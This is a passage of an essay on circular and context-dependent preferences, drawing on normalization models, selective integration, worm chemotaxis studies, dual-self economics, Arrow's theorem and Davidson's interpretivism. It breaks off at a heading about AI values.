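Someone who stored only divisive scores would prefer the 50 from the narrow pair to the 86 from the wide trio. Someone who stored only range scores would be indifferent between those two but prefer the 50 from the narrow pair to the equally good 50 from the wide trio.

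Participants chose the best symbols from the trios slightly more often, if anything, than the best symbols from the pairs, whereas the divisive rule predicts that they would value them less. They chose the 50 from the wide trio less often than the 50s that had been the best in their groups, which fits the range rule. Two other results did not quite fit that rule. People preferred the 86s to the narrow 50s, so the actual payoffs still had some influence, and they rated the middle symbols almost as low as the worst ones. Across eight experiments with 500 people in total, Bavard and Palminteri rejected the divisive rule and favoured a version of the range rule with a curved scale. People's direct ratings of the symbols agreed closely with their choices.

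A reviewer, whose comments were published with *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, objected that divisive normalization is a theory of what happens during a choice. The reviewer cited Webb, Glimcher and Louie's *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, in which the theory makes few predictions about choices between two options, the only kind in the final part of the experiment. This is a fair defence of the original theory, so the experiment counts against divisive normalization of learned rewards but not necessarily against normalization among snacks shown together during a choice.

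The range rule has its own problems outside learning. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a decoy that lay inside the range of the existing options. A theory that weights each attribute by its range predicts that such a decoy won't change people's relative preferences. But the decoy did change them on average, and its effect varied a lot from person to person.

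In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative in human value-learning* (2025), 98 people in two experiments learned about two good options and a worse one, then estimated what each was worth. They gave lower estimates for both good options when the worse one was fairly valuable than when it was poor. They made these estimates before the choice phase, so the distortion was already there after learning. A strict range rule, which scores the best option 1 however good the worst one is, would not predict the lower estimate for the best option. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) points to a different influence, people's tendency to repeat actions they have often taken. If this tendency explains some of the odd choices between symbols from different groups, those choices reflect habit rather than stored values.

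Whatever the exact rule, people in these experiments can end up preferring one symbol to another that pays the same. This is a mistake, because they want the money and would change their minds if they saw the average payoffs. A person's liking for a friend or a view may also depend on what she was comparing it with when she came to like it, but she can't look up a true payoff to correct her liking. If she remembers only how the view ranked among the ones she knew at the time, her memory may not determine how it compares with a view from somewhere else.

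### Where circles can come from

Neither rule can produce a circle among three options if the brain applies it to each pair as a whole. In any pair, the option with the higher value gets the higher score, so the choices follow the values. A circle can arise if the brain scales the parts of an option separately before adding them up.

Landry and Webb (2017), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose a model of this kind. In a choice between x and y, each attribute of x counts as a share of what the two options have between them:

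V(x against y) = x₁/(x₁ + y₁) + x₂/(x₂ + y₂) + … + xₙ/(xₙ + yₙ)

Each of the renter's three flats gets 3 points on the criterion where it is best, 2 where it is in the middle and 1 where it is worst. In the order nature, commute, size, the small flat scores 3, 2, 1, the large flat 2, 1, 3 and the mid-sized flat 1, 3, 2, so each totals 6. But when she compares the small flat with the large one, the small flat gets 3/5 + 2/3 + 1/4 = 1.52, and the large flat gets 2/5 + 1/3 + 3/4 = 1.48. By the same margin, the large flat beats the mid-sized one and the mid-sized one beats the small one. Landry and Webb's model thus produces her circle without any noise, and they list such cycles among the patterns it explains.

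Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, reach a similar result with selective integration, in which a person comparing two options gives less weight to the lower sample each time a new pair arrives. Suppose three options produce the samples A (3, 2, 1), B (2, 1, 3) and C (1, 3, 2), and the person compares them two at a time, halving the lower sample in each pair.

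| Comparison | Samples after halving the losers | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3, 2, ½ against 1, ½, 3 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| B against C | 2, ½, 3 against ½, 3, 1 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| C against A | ½, 3, 2 against 3, 1, ½ | 5.5 to 4.5 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although all three have the same total. Their numbers are those of the small, large and mid-sized flats, so a renter who considered one criterion at a time and half ignored whichever flat was behind would have the same circular preferences.

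Three of the experiments found that people weigh evidence in this way. In the fourth, the researchers built three equally good options so that each won more samples than the next, as in the table. People's choices formed circles by Tversky's majority measure.

Switching between transitive rankings can also produce such circles. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility framework* (2017) connects selective integration to two probabilistic models of transitive preference, so the behaviour may be closer to ordinary consistent preferences with some noise than it looks. Still, the researchers predicted which options would produce a circle, so accidental switching is a less natural explanation here than it was for Tversky's gambles.

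The more surprising claim is that selective integration helps, because it protects the choice against "late" noise, which enters after the person has taken in the samples. Suppose X produces 3, 2, 3 and Y produces 2, 3, 2, so X leads 8 to 7. Halving the lower sample in each pair gives X 3, 1, 3 and Y 1, 3, 1, which widens the lead to 7 to 5. If late noise then shifts the difference at random with a standard deviation of 2, a person who halved the lower samples would pick X about 84% of the time, compared with about 69% for a person who added up everything accurately.

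The policy favors the worse option when the better one wins rarely but by a lot. If X produces 5, 3, 3 and Y produces 2, 4, 4, X is better by 11 to 10, but halving the lower number in each pair makes it lose by 8 to 9. Whether the policy improves choices overall therefore depends on how noisy the later stages are and how often such cases come up. In experiments, Tsetsos and his co-authors found that relying on selective integration protected choices against late noise. People with more late noise also relied on it more, as one would expect if they had adapted to their own limits.

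### Circles in a worm

Nobody has yet traced a circular preference in humans from the nerve cells to the choice, but two teams have come close to doing so in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, placed two attractive smells or tastes near the edges, and counted how many worms went to each. They tested every pairing of 28 options, including a blank. The worms were mostly consistent. More than 85% of the time, they preferred the option that was more attractive on its own. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% produced a circular preference.

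In one very reliable circle, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can choose in a circle even when each member is consistent, so the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. On the second test these worms preferred diacetyl, like the rest, so they were not a minority with a different ranking.

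The worms' preferences formed a circle because one smell interfered with another. A faint background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole less attractive to the worms, and a moderate background made them avoid it. A background of trimethylthiazole did not change how attractive diacetyl was. Iwanir and colleagues then recorded the sensory neurons using a protein that glows when a cell is active. When diacetyl was present, one pair of cells, which drives the worm forward, responded less to trimethylthiazole, while another pair, which makes the worm turn, became more active. The researchers note that the interference has to be unequal to produce a circle, since equal effects in both directions would cancel out.

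Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways*, found the same lopsidedness when they added a third smell to a choice between two. The third smell usually made no difference, but it did when it acted on a cell that detects the worms' favourite smell but not their second choice. Butanone, for instance, weakened their preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine, and some combinations of smells reversed the preference. In mutant worms with two copies of the cell that detects butanone, reversals happened at lower doses.

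Cohen and colleagues tested whether the worms had a good reason to reverse their preference, since in the wild benzaldehyde and butanone together might come from something harmful. The worms found a mixture of the two more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, so the researchers concluded that the reversal was "a 'bug', not a 'feature'".

This fits the formulas. When context scales all the options by the same amount, choices become less reliable but the options keep their order. When it scales them unequally, the order can change even without noise. The worm's circles are also a reason not to infer incoherent values too quickly from incoherent choices. A worm presumably has no views about what matters and no feelings it regards as appropriate, so it doesn't value anything in Scheffler's sense, yet interference between smells can still make its choices circular. Its choices aren't normally circular.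 Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) found, as their title puts it, that *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*.

### Does efficient mean part of valuing?

Glimcher calls human choice "efficiently irrational". Storing and comparing values precisely uses energy, although economists used to assume that people could do it perfectly without using any resources. Each further improvement in precision also helps less than the one before, so at some point the energy needed to remove the remaining inconsistencies would outweigh the benefit. Glimcher thinks evolution has brought our brains close to that point. In *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) claim more specifically that normalization produces the fewest choice errors possible given the limits on neurons.

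The evidence suggests that the processes by which people form and compare values also produce some of their inconsistencies. This claim about mechanism is better supported for some inconsistencies than for others, because the behavioural evidence for divisive normalization is mixed. The evidence does not establish the stronger conclusion that incoherence is part of valuing and that we should leave it alone.

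This does not show that the inconsistencies are part of what people value. A shopper who rounds every price to the nearest five euros may be using her time well, even if rounding sometimes leads her to buy the more expensive of two identical lamps. She still doesn't want to pay more for the same lamp. Similarly, the energy that the coffee drinker's brain saves is not something she wants from her coffee.

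The efficiency argument seems to assume that values and errors are separable. The claim that normalization minimises errors requires a definition of error, and that requires a value for each option that does not depend on the person's noisy choice. Tsetsos and colleagues could measure accuracy because they had set the right answer themselves, and Bavard and Palminteri could because they knew the reward for every symbol. These experiments are good tests of how people handle a known quantity under pressure, but by design they leave out people whose values are not settled.

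If a person's brain no longer had late noise, selective integration would have only disadvantages, so a brain that adapted to the change would stop discounting the losing samples. It would then compute a total of 6 for each of A, B and C, and the person would be indifferent among them instead of preferring them in a circle. If she had only ever wanted the highest total, she would keep all of her values.

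The renter's case is different because the scores of 3, 2 and 1 assume that being nearest to nature is worth exactly as much as being the largest. If her own attitudes settle how the criteria compare, a brain with less noise would apply those weights more accurately and give her the ranking she already had. If they do not, reducing the noise would not supply the scores, although her brain would add them up perfectly once it had them.

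She might also agree with some of the scaling. An extra room could matter a great deal to her when the other flat has one room and hardly at all when it has six, and she might say so after thinking it over. A formula like Landry and Webb's would then describe something she cares about, and if her brain stopped scaling rooms this way, her values would be slightly different. Landry and Webb present the formula as a theory of how people choose, and it can't show which parts of the scaling she would endorse.

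An experiment could get closer to an answer by giving people more time, clearer displays and larger rewards for careful choices, then checking whether their circles disappear and whether each person settles on the same ranking every time. The existing evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues, people with more late noise relied more on the policy that produces circles, so people with less of that noise should produce fewer. But in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment with gambles, the students who changed their answers least often produced slightly more circles than the rest. Those students may have been applying a shortcut consistently, or their choices may have reflected what they really preferred.

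## Models in which one person contains several valuing systems

A person's preferences may be incoherent even when her brain makes no errors, because it evaluates the options in more than one way and the results conflict. Economists, neuroscientists and psychologists have built models in which this happens. The models differ on which evaluation expresses what the person values, and therefore on whether her preferences could become coherent without her losing her values.

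### A planner and a doer

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977) describes a person as a planner, who cares about satisfaction over a whole lifetime, and a series of doers, who each care only about satisfaction now. To restrain the doers, the planner can lock money away in a pension or make spending feel bad. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) identifies the version that Thaler and Shefrin published in 1981 as the first economic model with two selves.

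In this model, the planner's aims are the person's own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded Thaler the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that self-control problems prevent people from carrying out their optimal plans even when they can compute them. On that view, a doer who spends the rent money acts against what the person values.

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) makes the two selves more alike. The long-run and short-run selves enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but this takes effort that lowers the utility of both. For example, a diner who passes up the most tempting dish gives up some immediate pleasure, and the effort might lower her utility by a further 0.1 times the square of that pleasure.

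| Dish | Pleasure now | Effect later | Total | Total minus effort, no cake on the menu | Total minus effort, cake on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | +6 | 8 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Cheese | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cake | 10 | −10 | 0 | – | 0 |

A person might choose salad over cheese when those are the only dishes, but cheese over salad when there is also cake. Fudenberg and Levine show that this can happen whenever the effort of self-control rises faster than the temptation. They assumed that it rises this way because of experiments in which people resisted temptation less well while memorising something.

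They also prove that the contest between the two selves has the same solution as a single decision problem. The diner is consistent once we count the effort of resisting cake as part of ordering salad. A friend who wanted to help could ask the waiter not to mention the cake. Her incoherence is therefore separable from her values, but partly because the model assumes that both selves like the same things and that only the long-run self has a view about the future. The model does not show that the long-run self is always right about how much the future matters. Someone who has put off every holiday for thirty years might decide that her short-run self was right to want them sooner.

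### Habits and plans

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a different division. A model-based system predicts an action's outcome and evaluates it by what the animal wants now. A habitual system stores one number for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it. The stored number is quick to use but can be out of date. Suppose a rat's stored value for pressing a lever is 10, and each press moves it a tenth of the way towards the value of the latest reward. If the reward becomes worthless, the stored value is still 5.9 after five more presses.

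Experimenters have tested this by training rats to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats then press less, but rats with long training often keep pressing for food they no longer want. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is currently less uncertain.

Both systems estimate how much reward an action will bring, so when they disagree because a habit is out of date, the habit is wrong. A woman who drives towards her old office on her first day in a new job doesn't value the old office, and she would lose nothing she cares about if the habit disappeared. Outdated habits are probably the clearest case of separable incoherence among the models with several systems, although they are harder to demonstrate in people than in rats. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported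 five failed attempts to produce such habits in people through long training.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time. He argues that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size A after a delay of D is now worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a woman gets 60 units of enjoyment from staying up to watch television and 100 from being rested the next day, and that k is 1 per day. The table gives what each is worth to her this evening, for tonight and the next three nights.

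| Night | Television | Being rested the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 30 | 33.3 |
| Third night | 20 | 25 |
| Fourth night | 15 | 20 |
| All four | 125 | 128.3 |

She wants to stay up tonight and go to bed early from tomorrow. But tomorrow night, television will again be worth 60 to her and rest only 50. Ainslie treats this as a bargaining problem between her present self and her later selves, none of whom can bind the others. If she believes that tonight's choice will set the pattern for all four nights, she does better by going to bed. Ainslie thinks willpower works this way, with each choice serving as a precedent, so that breaking a rule once makes her expect to break it again.

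In this model, a person's values are something like the agreement that her successive selves manage to keep, and no single self has her true values. The selves might have kept a different agreement. For example, she could adopt a rule for every night or one that exempts Fridays, and the discount formula doesn't favour either. Unless she already has a view about which rule is better, her attitudes don't determine how she should become consistent. Ainslie also warns that strict rules can make people rigid, so that they keep a rule after it has stopped serving its purpose.

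### Does the brain value immediate rewards separately?

The main test of whether people have separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards started with a simpler formula than Ainslie's. A reward counts in full if it comes today, and its value is multiplied by β × δᵗ if it comes after t days, where β and δ are at most 1. If β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, $11 tomorrow is worth $8.80 today, so a person takes $10 today instead. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $10 is worth $8 and the $11 is still worth $8.80, so she prefers to wait the extra day for the $11.

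Samuel McClure and colleagues suggested in 2004 that β and δ reflect different brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, with amounts from $5 to $40 and delays of up to six weeks. Several areas that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money today. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. When people turned down money today for a larger sum later, these parts were more active than the reward areas.

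But an impatient person values money today more than the same money in a month, so a single system that tracked the value of everything on offer would also respond more strongly to choices that included money today. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tried to separate the two explanations by measuring brain activity while people chose between a fixed sum now and a larger sum later. In the areas attributed to an impulsive system, activity fell with delay at about the same rate as the value that each person's choices gave to the delayed money. If those areas were an impulsive system, their activity should have fallen more steeply than that.

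Later work by Glimcher and Kable also questioned the behaviour that the two systems were supposed to explain. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie gave ten people between 576 and 720 choices each and found that the results did not fit models of inner conflict. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) proposed that people discount from the soonest reward on offer rather than from the present. On this account, a person can be as impatient when choosing between two delayed rewards as when choosing between an immediate reward and a later one.

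A single system of this kind need not be coherent. Suppose someone compares two sums by dividing each by one plus the number of months she would wait for it beyond the sooner of the two. She prefers $10 now to $19 in one month, because 19/2 is 9.5. She prefers $19 in one month to $37 in two, because 37/2 is 18.5. But she prefers $37 in two months to $10 now, because 37/3 is about 12.3. Her preferences are circular even though she has only one valuing system. Fudenberg and Levine's diner, by contrast, has two selves but ranks options consistently by total. We therefore can't tell whether a person's values are coherent just by counting the valuing systems in her brain.

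Researchers have not fully resolved whether the brain has one valuing system or several. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* sets out both views and notes that in studies of dieting, one prefrontal area seems to combine how healthy a food is with how good it tastes. In *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, Ye and Wang (2023) examined patterns of brain activity instead of overall levels and found that areas linked to value and to self-control both help distinguish different choices over time. *Delay discounting without decision-making* reports that some areas respond to immediacy even when people have no choice to make.

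People may treat immediate rewards differently from delayed ones without having two systems that each set their own values. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt people's left lateral prefrontal cortex. People chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. This fits a model in which one part of the brain produces a valuation and another helps people act on it. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* cites a model with five brain systems, only one of which computes value. The others handle perception, memory, comparison and movement.

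### Three orderly desires and one circle

Incoherence can also arise from several desires that don't set the present against the future, as in the renter's circular preferences. The table shows which flat each of the renter's desires favours when she compares the flats by counting advantages. C, D and E are Thoma's labels for the small, mid-sized and large flats.

| Comparison | Better for size | Better for commute | Better for nature | She prefers |
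|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D | D | D | C | D |
| D or E | E | D | E | E |
| E or C | E | C | C | C |

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. In 1954 Kenneth May looked for it in individuals by asking 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen of them had the circular preferences that would result from choosing, in each pair, the partner who was better on more traits.

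Counting advantages is a crude rule, so it would be natural to look for a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that for groups of voters no rule meets a short list of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out. If we replace the voters with one person's desires, the conditions are:

1. The rule works whatever rankings her desires produce.
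2. It always gives a complete, transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
3. If every desire ranks one option above another, the rule does too.
4. No single desire always gets its way.
5. How the rule ranks two options depends only on how each desire ranks those two.

With at least three options and two or more desires, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all five.

The proof is short if we also assume that the rule treats all desires alike and all options alike. The renter's desires split two to one on every pair of flats, so the rule must settle all three comparisons in the same way. If the two desires prevail each time, she gets the circle above, and if the one prevails, she gets the circle in reverse. The remaining possibility is that the rule treats every such split as a tie. Suppose, then, that two desires rank three other flats X, Y, Z and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. X ties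 with Z, and Z ties with Y, so a transitive ranking would have to make X tie with Y, although every desire ranks X above Y. Arrow's full theorem replaces the assumption of equal treatment with the weaker one that no desire is a dictator.

A person could give up the fifth condition and award points for position, as Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections. If each flat gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, all three flats score 3. If the agent adds a flat that is slightly worse than D in every respect, and the places now earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, D scores 6, E scores 5 and C scores 4. If the extra flat is a slightly worse copy of E instead, E comes first. The renter's preferences no longer form a circle, but her ranking now depends on which inferior flats the agent shows her.

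Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* reports the philosopher Susan Hurley's 1985 objection that Arrow's conditions don't suit a single person. The first condition concerns what would happen if the desires ranked the same options differently. But a desire for space ranks flats by size, so its ranking can't change unless the flats do. This is a good objection to copying Arrow's framework exactly. It helps the renter less, because the market contains enough different flats to produce nearly every pattern of rankings, and she presumably wants one way of comparing them all.

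### Whether desires have comparable strengths

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so one way to avoid its result is to use the strengths of the desires as well. Arrow left strengths out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. That reason is weaker when the desires belong to one person. The renter has all three desires herself and may know she would put up with ten more minutes on the train for a second bedroom.

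However, precise desires are not enough. Thoma points out that someone could like a flat in exact proportion to its floor area, and in exact proportion to its closeness to open country, but have no attitude that compares the two, or only a vague one. Suppose we again score the flats 3, 2 and 1 on each criterion, but count one criterion double.

| Weighting | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
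| Size counts double | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Commute counts double | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Nature counts double | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Each of the unequal weightings gives a different winner, so whether the renter's circle is separable depends on whether her attitudes settle the weights.

Some facts of this kind are probably true of most people. The renter would not commute an extra four hours a day to gain one square metre, which rules out some weights but may leave a wide range. Asking her for an exact number would not settle the matter, because people will usually give one, and the experiments with bets suggest that the answer can depend on how the question is put. The brain's value signal seems to place very different goods on one scale, but it also changes with the alternatives, so it is not conclusive either.

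Some people may choose without working out a total value for each option. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* reports that people differ in whether they compare options attribute by attribute or value each option as a whole. Brain scans can only partly distinguish these strategies, because the preference strengths predicted by the models of the two strategies were correlated at 0.66 in choices about time and 0.47 in choices about other people.

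### What making the whole coherent does to the parts

The renter could try to become coherent by silencing a desire. If she stopped caring about nature, she would still prefer E to D for its size and D to E for its commute. To get a full ranking without setting any weights, she would have to silence two of her three desires and care only about size, for example, which would be a large change in her values. Silencing an outdated habit changes nothing she values, and silencing a doer falls in between, since most of what the doer enjoys is worth enjoying.

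Setting exact weights on her desires is less disruptive, because every desire still counts. If she already had rough weights, she is only making them more exact. If she had none, she is adding something new but doesn't have to give anything up. The exception is when she values something in a way that rules out weighing it. For example, someone who thinks that weighing a friendship against other things would betray it can't assign it a weight and keep that attitude.

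She could also keep all her desires and prefer one flat to another only when they all agree. This rule can't produce a circle if each desire has a complete ranking, because if every desire ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every desire also ranks X above Z. But her desires disagree about every pair among C, D and E, so she would have no preference between any of them, and the rule wouldn't determine which one to rent. These are preferential gaps rather than ties, because a slightly larger version of D would still be worse than C for nature, so she still wouldn't prefer it to C.

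Binder shows that preferences can again form a circle if the desires behind them leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a doctor is comparing four jobs. As a parent, she prefers job 1 to job 2 and job 3 to job 4. As a doctor, she prefers job 2 to job 3 and job 4 to job 1. She has no other preferences in either role. It seems reasonable for her to prefer one job to another overall if she prefers it in one role and has no preference in the other. But then she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1, although her preferences in the two roles never conflict over any pair.

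Binder also finds a condition that prevents this. Whenever one side of a person ranks x above y and another ranks y above z, some side must rank x above z. The doctor fails the condition because neither side of her ranks job 1 above job 3. Even if one side did, some side would also have to rank job 3 above job 1, because one side prefers job 3 to job 4 and the other prefers job 4 to job 1. To meet the condition, her two sides would have to start disagreeing about jobs 1 and 3. Her existing attitudes don't determine which side should take which view.

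### Are the parts real?

Critics can object that dividing a person into parts only redescribes what she does. Whether a woman eats a cake or refuses it, a theorist can attribute the choice to her doer or her planner. Some of the models are open to this objection. Embrey describes a group of selves, each of which takes control with some probability, and notes that this assumption loses no generality when there are two possible outcomes, because one self or the other must prevail. Embrey also suggests that framing, habit and mood could all work by triggering one self or another. A theory that can explain any choice doesn't help us decide which choices express the person's values.

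More specific models make predictions that could fail. Fudenberg and Levine predict that people will spend a small, unexpected sum in full if it arrives as cash, but will save some of it if it arrives in the bank. They use this to explain why people turn down small favourable bets but accept much larger risks. In their account, people judge small winnings by what they would spend that day, and large ones by the effect on the rest of their lives. But Fudenberg and Levine say their model could equally well describe one self with two interacting subsystems, so its success would not show that a person contains two selves.

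Neural evidence is a stronger reply, especially for habits. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum stopped pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect, making rats act from habit after only moderate training. Both results would be hard to explain if "habit" and "plan" were just two names for whatever the rat did.

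The evidence is less clear for patience. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation to show that an area involved in thinking about one's own future helps people wait for larger rewards. This could be because patient people imagine the future more vividly, rather than because a separate planner values it more.

Some psychologists argue instead that teenagers are impulsive because their reward system matures before their capacity for control. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* links impatience to testosterone, which rises in puberty. But it also reports that part of the ventral striatum, which McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards, was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. The researchers took this as a sign that the area tracks value in general.

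The objection matters less for the renter, because her circle does not depend on how many brain systems produce her three desires.

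## Whether an incoherent agent has preferences at all

Each of the renter's three desires is consistent, and her preferences form a circle only when she combines them. Suppose another woman's choices among the same flats follow no pattern. She swaps the small flat for the large one at noon and refuses the same swap at one o'clock. The reasons she gives have nothing to do with what she picks, and she is equally content with whatever she gets. Donald Davidson, one of the inventors of the money pump, thought that such a person would have no preferences at all, rather than extremely incoherent ones.

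### Davidson's argument

Davidson wanted to know how anyone can work out what another person believes, wants and means. A single choice doesn't settle it. A man who picks the small flat may love nature, or he may have misread the floor plan and think it is the biggest. The argument, which runs through the essays in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), goes roughly like this:

1. What a person does and says fits many combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings.
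2. An interpreter can choose among these only by assuming that the person's attitudes mostly fit together and make sense by the interpreter's own standards.
3. So nobody could find preferences in behaviour that showed no such pattern.
4. There is nothing more to having a preference than what the best interpretation would attribute to the person.
5. So a creature without such a pattern has no preferences, and therefore no incoherent ones.

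The philosopher Henry Jackman summarizes Davidson as holding that a "constitutive ideal of rationality" constrains how we apply mental terms but not physical ones. Davidson wrote in 1974 of "the irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude".

The argument requires a lot of coherence, but not perfect coherence, because an interpreter can recognise a mistake only if much of what the agent believes and wants makes sense. To say that the ice-cream eater's preferences are circular, we have to assume that he means the same thing by "pistachio" each time, that he knows what is in the bowl, and that he likes flavour and dislikes acid reflux.

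Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational by their own standards, as when they act against their own judgement of what is best. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the essays, he explained this by treating the mind as several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and emotions. A person can't easily believe an open contradiction, but she can keep the two beliefs apart, "accepting separately each of two contradictory propositions", as Davidson put it.

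### Having preferences and ascribing them

The first three steps are about how we find out what someone prefers, and only the fourth is about what it is to prefer something. A patient can have a disease that produces no symptoms, even though a doctor can't diagnose it. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985), who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, sees little difference between inferring the structure of someone's beliefs and inferring the probabilities of radioactive decay. We can't observe either directly, and both take elaborate experiments. The comparison supports the same distinction, because atoms would decay at the same rate even if nobody could measure it.

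According to Cavell, Davidson answers that we have no concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like beyond what the best interpretation finds. This is convincing for the woman whose choices follow no pattern. If nothing she did, said or felt in any circumstances would fit one preference better than another, it is hard to see what a hidden preference would consist of. The answer is less convincing when something prevents a preference from showing, as brain damage may have done in the patients who contradicted themselves.

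Davidson also tied preference to speech. Suppes quotes him as writing that "all the standard ways of testing" theories of decision "rely on the use of language". Suppes replies that a dog waiting at the door expects its owner, and that long before children can talk, they have beliefs about where they can safely crawl. He also argues that experimenters can test decision theory without interpreting anyone's speech. The studies of starlings and worms support this point, since the researchers only had to count choices. But the worms chose mostly consistently and presumably value nothing, so consistent choices are not enough to show that a creature has values.

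### How much incoherence is too much?

Davidson's argument doesn't set a threshold, but a natural comparison is someone who decides by tossing a coin. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so the coin-tosser's choices are circular 25% of the time. In one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets of gambles, the students' choices were circular about 59% of the time. Their choices were less transitive than the coin-tosser's but much easier to predict. An interpreter could even explain them, for instance by supposing that the students preferred whichever gamble was more likely to give the higher payout.

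So the argument shows that preferences need an intelligible pattern, but circular preferences can have one. To rule out a person whose preferences were all circular, Davidson would need his separate claim that "prefers", like "longer than", has to be transitive.

Interpreters can also be too charitable. When someone makes circular choices one after another, an interpreter can always explain them by saying that she changed her mind. If interpreters always took the most coherent reading, nobody would ever count as incoherent, and saying that people are mostly coherent would be uninformative. Repeating the questions helps test whether people changed their minds. Some of Butler and Pogrebna's students gave the same circular answers twice, so they would have had to change their minds in the same way both times.

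When a person's choices are inconsistent, her attention, emotions and regrets can still be evidence of what she values. The renter may ask about the nearest woods whichever flat she picks that day, and later regret her choice if there are none. This is good evidence that she values nature, although it doesn't rank the flats. Each sign is ambiguous by itself, as Dohrn pointed out about Macbeth's remorse. The renter's sadness about the lost meadow counts as valuing nature partly because she would have been relieved if someone had saved it. If she felt grief, relief and boredom about meadows at random, we would have no reason to say that she valued them. A person can therefore value something even if her choices are inconsistent, but her feelings and reasons must have some consistency.

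### Coherent within a context

Vlaev (2018), in *Local Choices*, argues that people are coherent only locally. He hypothesizes that they have no inner scale of value and instead build their preferences on the spot, by comparing the options in front of them with each other and with whatever they happen to remember. In one theory of this kind, the renter would judge a 30-minute commute by counting how many remembered commutes it beats. It beats one of three if she remembers commutes of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, but all three if she remembers commutes of 35, 45 and 60.

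Vlaev reviews existing experiments. In some, how much people would pay to avoid an electric shock depended on how painful their recent shocks had been and on how much money the experimenter had randomly given them for that round. Others concern the compromise effect, people's tendency to favour a middle option over extreme ones. Hurrying people weakened the effect, though it should have strengthened it if the effect were a shortcut to save effort. Vlaev concludes that longer deliberation made people focus more on how the options compared with one another. He also cites evidence of consistency within a stable setting, such as auctions in which bidders come close to the rational strategy after some practice.

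This is good evidence that context affects valuation, but it doesn't establish that people have no scale at all. A noisy scale, or one that the brain adjusts to the options present, would produce many of the same results, and Vlaev mentions a model based on neural data that assumes a noisy scale. Bavard and Palminteri's participants, for instance, kept some information about absolute payoffs. Vlaev concludes that people's choices are "rank-correlated across contexts". He suggests that this stability comes partly from the fact that people live in similar surroundings every day and remember how they chose before.

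The hypothesis fits Davidson's argument fairly well, because an interpreter can make sense of someone who is coherent in each setting. But it changes what an adviser could mean by preserving a person's values. If Vlaev is right, there is no master ranking to protect. The adviser could preserve the person's rankings within each setting, the considerations she responds to, and whatever agreement there is between settings. Where the rankings conflict, the person could think about both settings together, but on Vlaev's view this creates a new context, and there is no special reason to treat her conclusion there as what she valued all along.

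### Coherence as a sign that an AI has values

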